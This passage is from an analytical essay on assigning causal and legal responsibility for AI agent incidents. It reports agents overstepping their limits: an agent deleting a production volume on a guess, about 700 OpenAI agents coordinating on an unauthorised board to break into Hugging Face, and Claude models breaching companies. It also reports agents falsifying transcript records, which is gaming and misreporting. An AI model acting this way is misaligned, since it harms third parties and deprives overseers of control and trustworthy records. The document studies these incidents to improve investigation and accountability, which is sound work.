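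The system could miss a cause when a backup is still ready to act. Suppose B's delete request arrives just after A's. The gate removes B's request because it had no effect, but in a replay without A's request, B's goes through and the volume disappears anyway. Unless the witness also blocked B's request, A's would fail the check, and the system would report no cause for a deletion that A's request carried out.

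Other results don't depend on accepting the degrees. In 300 simulated accidents, an outside event did the harm and no agent contributed. The language-model judges named a culprit every time, although their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. That is wrong on any reasonable definition of responsibility. These cases were easy for the auditing system because no message led to the accident, but the judges' errors are a serious warning for anyone who asks a model to assign blame from an incident log.

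Another test used pairs of accidents with identical message texts. In one accident of each pair, two commands took effect, and in the other, a lock stopped the second command. Any method that reads only the text has to give the same answer for both accidents, so it must be wrong about one of them. Telling them apart requires evidence of what each command did, which an investigator of a deletion would have to get from the cloud provider.

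Computing time is another limit. An analysis took 0.92 seconds with eight interacting candidates and 62 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each added candidate. At that rate, 40 candidates would take about 130 years. The system also misses influence outside the recorded messages. When the developers moved 31% of the coordination out of those messages, 0.157 of the responsibility went undetected, though the system didn't assign it to anyone else.

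### The duty standard decides who is culpable

None of the 42 real robot accidents involved two causes that were each sufficient. Whenever several things had failed, the accident needed all of them. The developers took such cases, known as overdetermination, from legal and philosophical literature because they think a graded measure has to handle them. If agent incidents resemble these accidents, most causes will have a degree of 1, as the request, the token's authority and the missing confirmation do in the PocketOS incident. The degrees then won't help decide whom to hold responsible, and that will have to be decided from the duties.

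Causation should also be kept separate from breach because an attacker can make a blameless agent a cause of harm. *AUDITA* describes an attacker who follows the rule "if a certain colleague has sent a message, issue a harmful command and cite that message". The colleague's innocent message is then a but-for cause of the harm. In all 600 simulated attempts, this attack and a subtler one gave a blameless agent a degree of responsibility of 1. Signatures don't prevent this, since every message is genuine. The framed agent never counted as culpable, because it had breached no duty.

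Judging agents by their duties leaves some harmful mistakes with no agent to blame, because a solver can follow every rule, reason consistently and still get the answer wrong. The developers prove that if such errors occur, no standard based only on the recorded conduct can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong answer that caused harm, and they choose to clear the agents.

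The verdicts are therefore only as reliable as the list of duties. When the developers kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duty standard, culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict should always be reported with its duty standard. The PocketOS case leaves a lot of room for different verdicts, because the agent had written rules but nobody had registered duties for the companies.

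| Conduct | Breach | Degree for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent guessed and sent the request | Yes, by its own account | 1 |
| PocketOS left the token in a readable file | Only if it had a duty to keep tokens out of such files | 1, if the agent would have found no other |
| Railway's API deleted the volume at once | Only if the API had to match the dashboard's 48-hour delay | 1 |
| Railway kept backups on the same volume, as Crane says | Only if Railway had a duty to separate them | 0 |

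The middle column cannot be filled in by replaying an incident. If Railway had such a duty, the last row would show a breach without causation, although the same conduct has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the lost weekend.

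## What incident investigations can establish

*AUDITA* could check every verdict against a known answer because its incidents were constructed. After a real incident, nobody knows the answer in advance, and several companies may each hold part of the evidence. Investigators have to establish what the agent read, wrote and did before they can ask which part mattered.

### Hypotheses and the records that test them

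In August 2025 Ezell and colleagues proposed a framework that links each possible cause of an agent incident to the records that could confirm it or rule it out. They distinguish three kinds of cause. System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next and include the training data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors, such as a vague task, a tool with too much access or a web page with planted instructions, are specific to a particular use. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled its inputs. It may have overlooked or misunderstood something, chosen badly or carried out a good choice incorrectly.

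Cognitive errors are the factors closest to the harm, and the other two kinds lead to them. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean observable flaws in behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do. The table applies their framework to the PocketOS deletion.

| Hypothesis | Kind of factor | Evidence that would test it | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training made the model prone to delete things after an error | System | Training records, change logs, access to the model | Anthropic |
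| Cursor's own safeguards did not work | System | Full system prompt, logs of each component | Cursor |
| The token had more authority than its purpose required | Contextual | The token's settings, Railway's documentation | PocketOS and Railway |
| The error message was misleading | Contextual | The recorded tool result | PocketOS or Cursor |
| The agent took the volume for a staging volume | Cognitive | The model's reasoning before the request | Cursor or Anthropic |

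Public sources largely settle the third hypothesis and leave the others open. The missing records may not last. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if someone needs to investigate. They also recommend that incident reports state the model version, temperature and random seed, which are needed for a replay.

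In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two errors probably need different repairs, and investigators could determine which one occurred only from the model's logs and reasoning.

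The framework produces a list of candidate causes, and each still needs a counterfactual test, because a log may contain a planted instruction that the agent read but ignored.

### The confession as evidence

Crane presents the PocketOS agent's confession as "the agent on the record, in writing". When the agent wrote the confession, it could probably read the record of its run, and Crane's question made it obvious that something had gone wrong. A model can write a convincing explanation from such material whether or not it describes what led to the delete request.

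An investigator can check parts of the confession without trusting the agent. The log would show whether the agent looked up the volume's identifier or opened Railway's documentation before sending the request, and Crane has already compared the quoted rules with Cursor's published prompt. But the agent's statement that it "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging is a claim about why it acted. The best available check on that claim would be any reasoning the model wrote before the request, if Cursor or Anthropic kept it.

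That reasoning could be misleading too. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their step-by-step reasoning justified the answer in other ways and did not mention the pattern. Those models wrote their reasoning before answering, and an explanation written afterwards for the person who suffered the damage deserves less trust. Ezell and colleagues also cite a finding that penalising a model during training for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the reasoning and go on cheating.

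An investigator could test a confession by taking a run in which the agent asked for permission, replacing that step with a delete request, and then asking the agent why it deleted the volume. If the agent says it guessed, it is explaining a decision it never made, and the original confession may have come about in the same way. The investigator could also give the PocketOS log to a different model and ask it to explain the deletion as if it were the agent. An answer nearly identical to the confession would suggest that the confession contains little that isn't already in the log.

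So the confession is fair evidence of which rules the agent had, but weak evidence of why it broke them. The request is still a cause of the deletion, whatever the agent's reasons were.

### Seven hundred agents and one test

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised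 message board and that about 700 of these took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Was any single agent's action a cause of the attack? Suppose that any one of the 700 would have been enough to carry it out, and that all 700 took part because of the test setup. This is a simplifying assumption, not a finding. Let S be 1 if OpenAI uses this setup, Pᵢ be 1 if agent i takes part, and H be 1 if the attack happens:

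- Pᵢ = S for each of the 700 agents
- H = P₁ or P₂ or … or P₇₀₀

If one agent stays out, the other 699 still carry out the attack, so no agent passes the but-for test. The attack depends on a given agent only if the other 699 stay out, which takes 699 other changes, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/700. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the 700 actions together are a cause and each is part of it. Setting S to 0 prevents the attack without any other change, so the setup's degree of responsibility is 1.

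METR's findings count against the assumption. The investigators believe that the agents together reached several milestones in their wider effort to cheat that even long-running agents probably could not have reached alone. If the attack needed at least m of the 700 agents, each agent's degree is 1/(701 − m):

| Agents needed | Degree of each agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/700 |
| 100 | 1/601 |
| 350 | 1/351 |
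| 690 | 1/11 |
| 700 | 1 |

The degree stays tiny unless the attack needed nearly all the agents, so the rough conclusion holds even under a much weaker assumption. A more serious problem is that the formula treats the agents as interchangeable. One agent made two of the discoveries that gave the agents access to Hugging Face, and others coordinated the work. If no other agent would have made those discoveries in time, that agent's actions have a degree of 1. If another agent would have made them a little later, this is a case of preemption.

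There is some evidence of backup causes. Other agents had started a different message board about five hours before the founder started the main one. After OpenAI wiped an older board on 6 July, agents had built new ones by 8 July. Without this founder, the agents would therefore probably have gathered somewhere else. The founder's account would not have helped an investigator much, because the founder reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising how far it had inspired them.

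The setup's degree of 1 also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Compared with running no test at all, the setup is a cause only in the uninformative sense that training is a cause of everything a model does. Comparing it with a fully isolated setup is more useful. A narrower comparison, with the same setup after one more security repair, fails because the repair might only have sent the agents looking for another hole. In early July OpenAI closed the hole that agents had used in June, and within days they had found a second.

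The number of agents is also part of the setup, because behaviour too rare to show up in a small trial can be almost certain in a large one. To take invented figures, if each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 5,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one does so is about 98%.

### Motive and conditions

The investigators disagree about the agents' main goal. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August technical report describes a similar goal. METR concluded that their main goal was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In its analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, so most evidently had both goals.

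METR's view seems better supported, because many agents already had the flag. They had worked out how to derive it but believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the attack did not improve the agents' scores. If the agents had known there was no check, they could have submitted their flags and stopped, so their false belief may itself have been a but-for cause.

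METR's evidence was unusually rich, but it had gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. To check how complete these were, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents. Its analysis often took the point of view of the agent in the transcript, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive.

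Some agents had also falsified parts of the record. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had disguised a tool call or altered its result. These were small and obvious experiments, but METR cannot rule out subtler ones. OpenAI claims in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This appears to conflict with METR's account of altered results in the transcripts.

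The two investigations largely agree on the conditions that led to the attack. OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

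If the same ratio held for agents working independently, the probability that an unsolvable task was necessary for an agent's involvement would be at least 1 − 1/47, or about 98%. But these agents did not work independently. An agent with a solvable task might have joined only because others, stuck on impossible tasks, had already built the board, in which case the lower bound would be too low for the incident as a whole. "Unsolved" also doesn't quite mean "impossible". ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved as intended, which is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models never solved. Either the estimate is too high or the models passed some impossible tasks by cheating.

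The attack also followed several omissions, which are the main subject of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some evaluations, then resumed them on 7 July. The people leading the July response had not understood why the message board mattered. That may reduce their blame, in Chockler and Halpern's sense, but it does not affect whether the omissions were causes.

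### What the investigators tested

Few of these causal claims rest on an experiment. OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, so METR could not query it or replay a run.

| Imagined change | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations stay suspended after 5 July | The attacking agents started on 7 July or later | Follows from the dates |
| Production prompt and software | New test by OpenAI after the incident | Tested, with preliminary results |
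| A second model reviews risky actions | OpenAI ran the reviewer on recorded runs | Detection tested, prevention assumed |
| Less reasoning per agent | Rates of joining the board at different levels of effort | Compared, not rerun |
| Only solvable tasks | Share of unsolved tasks on the board | Compared, not rerun |
| Safety classifiers switched on | METR thinks they would probably have blocked many actions | Assumed for the attack itself |
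| Different training | Similar misconduct increased during one training run | Assumed |
| One particular agent absent | None | Assumed |

The first row is the most certain because it requires no guess about how an agent would have behaved. Agents that never ran could not have attacked anyone. But the row covers only this attack, because agents in training runs had been improvising message boards since May and might have caused a different incident later.

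The second row comes closest to an experiment. OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 with its products' system prompt and software. But the test changed the prompt and the software together, so it does not show which of them mattered. The technical report also describes the software as ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another. OpenAI stopped running the research model on 25 July, so the test may well have used a different one. "Can fall" may also describe the best case rather than the average.

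The reviewing model flagged most of the dangerous actions in every recorded run that OpenAI tested it on. In a real run, however, the agent would have responded to being blocked, and these agents had spent days looking for ways around obstacles. A recording can therefore show which actions a safeguard would have flagged, but not what the agent would have done next. The same difficulty arose with the agent that answers its own confirmation prompt.

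The classifiers block dangerous requests about hacking, and OpenAI switches them off because they would interfere with the tasks that ExploitGym measures. With them on, ExploitGym would hardly be the same test. Imagining them left on is therefore less useful than it looks, and better isolation is the more realistic alternative.

Training is the most important possible cause that has not been tested. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from past training runs and found that agents had earned rewards for probing their environment, and that such probing became more common during a run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the attack. The increase is consistent with that explanation, but OpenAI has not tested it by training a second model without those rewards and running it on ExploitGym. METR's investigation did not cover the role of training.

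### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet from third-party test environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their isolation. A "configuration error" had given the Claude models internet access, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

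The misconfiguration is an unusually clear cause because the alternative is specific. With the intended settings, the models would have had no direct way to reach the three organisations. Calling the misconfiguration a but-for cause still assumes that the models would not have broken out of the test by themselves, as OpenAI's agents did. That assumption seems reasonable because Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* describes all three Claude models as mistakenly believing that they were still inside a simulation.

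In Ezell and colleagues' terms, that is an error of understanding. METR found that OpenAI's agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, which is an error of decision-making. Similar intrusions can therefore need different fixes. Clearer information about what is real might have stopped a confused model, but would have made little difference to agents that already knew. Both diagnoses rely on the models' own reasoning, which has the weaknesses described above.

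The misconfiguration does not explain all of the models' behavior. Paganini (2026) writes in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the three models behaved differently once there was evidence that their targets were real. The differences could come from the models' training or from the scenarios, since each model also had a different scenario. Running all three models on all three scenarios, in a sealed copy, would separate the two effects.

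Anthropic found the three incidents among 141,006 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. An estimate of the risk that a model with internet access will attack somebody should count only the runs that had such access, and most of these runs may have had none.

### One root cause or many contributing factors

Investigators often say they are looking for "the root cause". Ezell and colleagues note that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI required a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents without explaining how to do one. In the simplest form of root cause analysis, the investigator asks why the harm happened, then why that cause happened, and continues until she reaches something fundamental.

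It is hard to know where to stop tracing the causes of an incident. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion because agents pooled their discoveries. They did so because many were stuck on impossible tasks, and the tasks were impossible because it is hard to tell whether a given flaw can be exploited. Another investigator could trace the intrusion to the decision to resume testing or to the rewards in training. These chains are all accurate, and none has a natural stopping point. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in the 1990s that serious failures in complex systems require several faults at once, so attributing them to one root cause is a mistake. OpenAI's technical report seems to support his view, since its aim was to understand "the root cause" and it identified three causes that acted together.

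Accident investigators in other fields map the contributing factors instead. Aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which Ezell and colleagues describe, sorts them into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' intrusion would be an unsafe act, the impossible tasks would be a precondition, the decision on 27 June would fall under supervision, and how information travelled within OpenAI would be an organisational influence. Mapping these factors makes it harder for investigators to stop at the agent's action. But the map can include factors that made no difference, so investigators still need to ask what would have happened without each one.

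An investigation also covers only what the investigators are allowed to examine. METR's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. None of these could appear among the causes, just as variables left out of a causal model cannot. METR is open about these limits and has argued elsewhere for broader inquiries. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether misconduct can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

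The most important cause is not always the best thing to fix. Suppose impossible tasks cause 90% of agents' attempts to break out of a test, and an extra barrier would stop half of all attempts, whatever their cause. Removing every impossible task would prevent more attempts than adding the barrier. But if testers can identify only a third of those tasks, removing them prevents 30% of attempts, while the barrier prevents 50%. Finding every impossible task is difficult in practice. OpenAI admits that it cannot guarantee that every task in its large training runs has a legitimate solution. In May, an agent began probing its surroundings because a spreadsheet task depended on links it could not open.

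A company may also repair things that played no part in the incident. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's technical report treats this as a separate chain of events, but those weaknesses still need fixing even though they did not cause the first intrusion. Crane wants cloud providers to publish how quickly they will recover lost data. A published commitment would not have saved his volume, but it might shorten an outage for another customer.

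Repairs can begin before people agree about causes. A third party had provided the environments in which Claude went wrong, but Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to choose repairs, though it leaves open how much of the responsibility was Anthropic's.

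## What people judge and what the law asks

Customers, journalists and jurors also decide who caused an incident, usually without a causal model or a replay. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on such judgments, with participants from the UK and the US.

### One bank hack, told in several ways

Each participant read a short fictional story. In the basic version, a user named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides to do this by hacking hundreds of bank accounts, which costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss, how blameworthy that party was and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party's contribution.

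The first study had 50 participants and used only the basic version. On average, they gave the AI a causal rating of 80.4 and Brown a rating of 42.2. The blame ratings were similar, at 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown. In their written explanations, participants most often mentioned intention and foreseeability (26%), followed by autonomy (20%) and breaking a norm (18%).

The later studies had about 160 participants each and changed who decided what. The table gives the mean causal ratings.

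| Study | Story | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The user orders the hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| 2 | The user asks for money; the AI chooses hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| 2 | The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48.1 | 78.2 | – |
| 3 | The AI orders a human to hack | 84.4 | 56.3 | – |
| 3 | The AI asks for money; the human chooses hacking | 92.7 | 27.4 | – |
| 4 | The user orders the hack; the developer ignored a warning | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
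| 4 | The AI chooses hacking; the developer tested too little | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| 5 | The user orders the hack | 88.7 | 51.8 (language model), 56.7 (acting component) | – |
| 5 | The AI chooses hacking | 25.0 | 68.7 (language model), 78.4 (acting component) | – |

In the second study, the ratings changed depending on whether the user or the AI had chosen the crime. The AI carried out the hack in every story, so its closeness to the harm can't explain the change. Giving the AI its own goal as well as the choice of crime made no significant difference.

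People judge a pair of humans differently. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 experiment by Cheung and colleagues, in which participants generally saw the person who carried out a harmful act as more of a cause than the person who told them to do it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that the judgments differ because a human can refuse such an instruction, while participants in their own study probably saw the AI as having little freedom to refuse.

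The third study tested this by swapping the roles. A human who hacked the bank on an AI's orders was rated 84.4, compared with 62.2 for an AI that did so on a human's orders. The human was also rated higher than the AI when each chose independently to hack. The story may explain some of the difference, because the AI that gives the orders wants money for its own political campaign, which participants may have found hard to take seriously.

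These results may partly explain why earlier research on blame for machines disagrees. According to Carro and Lagnado's review, people blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved, but in an agricultural scenario they blamed a robot less than a human or a company that made the same decision. In a healthcare setting, the two got similar ratings. Blaming an AI more than the human beside it is different from blaming it more than a human in its place, and in these experiments people sometimes did the first but not the second. This distinction doesn't resolve every conflict, since Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several.

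### Developers and components

The fourth study added the AI's developer. In one story, the developer's tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had not tested enough. Participants thought the developer who had seen the test results was better able to foresee the harm (80.8 against 61.7), but they did not blame the developer who had tested too little any less. This fits a standard under which ignorance does not excuse someone who should have checked. Hu and colleagues defend this standard because without it a company could avoid responsibility by doing inadequate safety tests.

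Carro and Lagnado report that when the AI chose the hacking, adding the developer lowered the user's causal rating from 50.9 to 38.1 but did not significantly change the AI's. It is doubtful that adding the developer caused this drop. The story in the second study said that the user, Brown, wanted the money for a political campaign, and the story with the developer left this out. The first study left it out too, and his rating there was 42.2. The difference between 42.2 and 38.1 could easily be chance.

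The fifth study described the AI as a language model that planned the hack and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, participants rated the tool higher than the model, and the user's rating fell to 25.0, well below 42.2. The effect on the user therefore seems more robust than the effect on the AI, which is smaller than reported. Carro and Lagnado say they averaged the two components' ratings, which would give 73.5, but they compare the language model's 68.7 with the undivided system's 79.5.

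These results suggest that people would see the agent in the PocketOS deletion as more of a cause than the user who gave it a routine task. They might see it as less of a cause if an article described the model, the coding tool and the cloud provider's API separately. But all five studies used the same deliberate crime, and people may be more lenient toward an agent that guessed wrong. The paper also has reporting errors. For example, it gives 159 recruits for the second study but 162 participants in the analysis.

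### Equally necessary, but not equally causal

In the basic story, the user's request and the AI's decision both seem necessary for the loss, so the but-for test counts both as causes and Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a degree of responsibility of 1. Participants gave the AI a causal rating nearly twice as high as the user's. However, they also thought the loss would have been more likely without the user than without the AI (38.3 against 16.1), so some of them may have imagined that another user's request would have led to the same crime. If so, the difference in causal ratings could partly reflect different beliefs about what would have happened without the user or without the AI.

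This can't explain the stories in which one party ordered the hack. When the user gave the order, participants thought the loss about equally unlikely without him (24.0) and without the AI (21.8), yet his causal rating was about 20 points higher than the AI's. When the AI gave the order, the two counterfactual ratings were nearly equal, but the human's causal rating was 28 points higher. When the story included the developer, participants thought the loss fairly likely even without the user (58.8), but still gave him the highest causal rating of the three parties.

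So people's causal ratings depend on something besides necessity. A ranking by normality accounts for the ratings in the basic story, where only the AI does anything improper. It works less well when both parties break the law, unless it treats a human's violation as worse than a machine's. Adding that assumption would describe the ratings correctly without explaining them.

An investigator shouldn't use such ratings to correct a formal verdict. They measure how people assign causal responsibility, which matters to a company that has to explain an incident or face a jury, but they cannot show whether blocking the request would have saved the volume.

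### Cause in fact and legal cause

In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant's carelessness was a cause in fact of the harm, usually by the but-for test. She also has to show that it was a legal cause, or proximate cause, meaning that it was connected closely enough to the harm for the defendant to be liable. The first requirement resembles the formal definitions of actual causation. The second limits liability, because nearly every harm has a great many but-for causes.

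Courts make exceptions to the but-for test when each of two causes was sufficient to produce the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a locomotive started a fire that may have merged with another fire before it burned the claimant's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in causing the damage. Many American courts now ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm.

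If a user's request and an attacker's injected instruction were each enough to cause a deletion, the injected instruction counts as a cause under the NESS test but not under the but-for test. A court using the substantial factor test would probably count it as a cause too. But "substantial" has no precise definition, so jurors may rely on the intuitions that Carro and Lagnado measured. They might then find that the AI's choice was a substantial factor and the user's request was not, although both were necessary. Carro and Lagnado's participants received no legal instructions, so it is unclear whether real jurors would do this.

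Legal cause usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that agents make this requirement hard to meet, because the developer can't predict a particular mistake and the user can't predict which series of tool calls the agent will choose. Yao cites a reply by the legal scholar Anat Lior, who would describe the harm more generally. Nobody could have predicted the exact course of the PocketOS deletion, but after the Replit incident nine months earlier, harm of that general kind was foreseeable. Yao accepts that general foreseeability can establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't show how to divide the fault among several parties.

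### Does the agent's decision break the chain?

Sometimes a later act, which lawyers call a superseding cause, frees an earlier wrongdoer from liability. An unforeseeable crime by a stranger can have this effect, while a foreseeable accident usually doesn't. Hart and Honoré observed that people give special weight to free and deliberate human acts when they choose among causes. If an AI agent's decision counted as such an act, everyone who had acted before it could argue that the decision freed them from liability.

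There are two good reasons to reject this. The law does not recognise an AI system as a person who could be sued instead, so the injured party might be left with nobody to claim from. And a later act normally does not excuse a defendant whose duty was to guard against that act. If a developer had a duty to keep its agent from deleting things on a guess, the developer can't use the agent's guess as an excuse. Similarly, a provider with a duty to include a confirmation step could not blame a mistaken request, because the step exists to catch such requests.

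The user's liability is harder to decide. Yao compares a user who sets only the goal to a client who hires an independent contractor. The client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, whereas an employer who controls how the work is done is liable for an employee's wrongs. In one of Yao's examples, taken from a *New York Times* report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. In Yao's view, a general request for access does not authorise such a commitment, and the developer or deployer may be liable if nothing in the system limited spending or required confirmation.

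Yao applies a different rule to an agent that abandons its task. An employer is not liable when an employee goes on a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. Yao applies this to a companion chatbot that gradually starts encouraging a user to harm himself, although nobody asked it to. The user is then not responsible for the chatbot's conduct, and the developer faces strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

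To tell the cases apart, Yao would have courts examine the log of the harmful step. They would ask whether a human had set a goal, whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects the step to that goal, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. At PocketOS, the deletion was apparently a bad way to fix the credential mismatch and so finish the task. Under Yao's test, it would therefore count as a method the agent chose and not as a frolic, so liability would tend to fall on whoever gave the agent unrestricted power.

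That could be Anthropic, Cursor, Railway or PocketOS itself. Yao's framework helps separate the user from the suppliers, but is less helpful for dividing liability among the suppliers. The contractor analogy is also incomplete, because a human contractor can be sued for his own methods and an agent can't. Yao therefore needs a separate argument for making the developer pay.

Under California's statute AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not assert that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), explains that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers cannot foresee, so courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blameworthiness. The law firm Baker Botts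 thinks courts would probably have rejected the defence even without the statute.

The statute removes a defence but doesn't make anyone liable. The claimant must still prove her case, and under FindLaw's text, defendants can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. A developer may therefore argue that the harm was unforeseeable or would have happened without the AI, but it can't avoid liability simply by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The permitted and barred arguments could be hard to tell apart. For example, a user who relies on Yao's frolic argument would be saying that the agent had left the task and was acting without direction, which is close to the barred defence.

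In a lawsuit over PocketOS, the bar would cover Anthropic and Cursor as developers and PocketOS as a user. It probably would not cover Railway, whose API only received the agent's request. Railway may therefore be able to use the chief executive's complaint about a "rogue customer AI" as an argument in a Californian court, while the other companies could not. Railway would still have to answer the objection that a confirmation step is meant to catch mistaken requests.

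### When a court may presume the causal link

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which deals with the difficulty of proving causation, covers defective products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness. But the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*.

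Article 10 of the directive makes the causal link easier to prove in two situations:

- The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The court must then presume that the defect caused the damage.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, but shows that what she cannot prove is likely. The court must then presume it.

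One example of complexity in the directive's recitals is a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence. That matters for agent incidents because the companies usually hold the logs. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

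Under the first presumption, a court infers that a defect caused the damage in a particular case because the defect typically causes damage of that kind. Suppose a court decides that the invented agent's tendency to delete the volume in 4% of runs with a credential mismatch is a defect. A deleted volume is the typical damage, so the court presumes that the defect caused this deletion. The manufacturer could try to rebut this by showing that an old script on the customer's machine would have deleted the volume anyway. The burden of investigating the backup cause therefore falls on the manufacturer, which is better able to replay the run.

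European courts had already allowed similar reasoning. According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an abnormally high failure rate, without proof that that particular device was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, the court let national courts rely on serious, specific and consistent presumptions to establish both defect and causation, even without a scientific consensus.

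The directive would not help PocketOS. The deletion came too early, only natural persons can claim compensation, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. A consumer whose home agent deleted the family photographs would have a better case. If the manufacturer fails to rebut the presumption of causation, the court treats the defect as the cause without establishing that it was, although a replay might have shown otherwise.

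### What moral responsibility adds to causation

Beckers sets out three conditions for an agent to be morally responsible for an outcome: the agent controlled its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. The third condition covers both knowledge and alternatives. If a train hits a car that illegally crosses the track and someone dies, the train driver is a cause of the death but is not responsible for it, because he could not have known the car would be there.

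Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), measure blameworthiness by how much an action raised the probability of the outcome compared with an alternative, as the agent saw it at the time. They reduce the result if the alternative was burdensome. Suppose an agent believes that a delete request has a 30% chance of deleting production data, and that asking the user first would lower this to zero. Its degree of blameworthiness for sending the request is at most 0.3, and close to 0.3 if asking takes little effort. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame lacked this comparison with alternatives.

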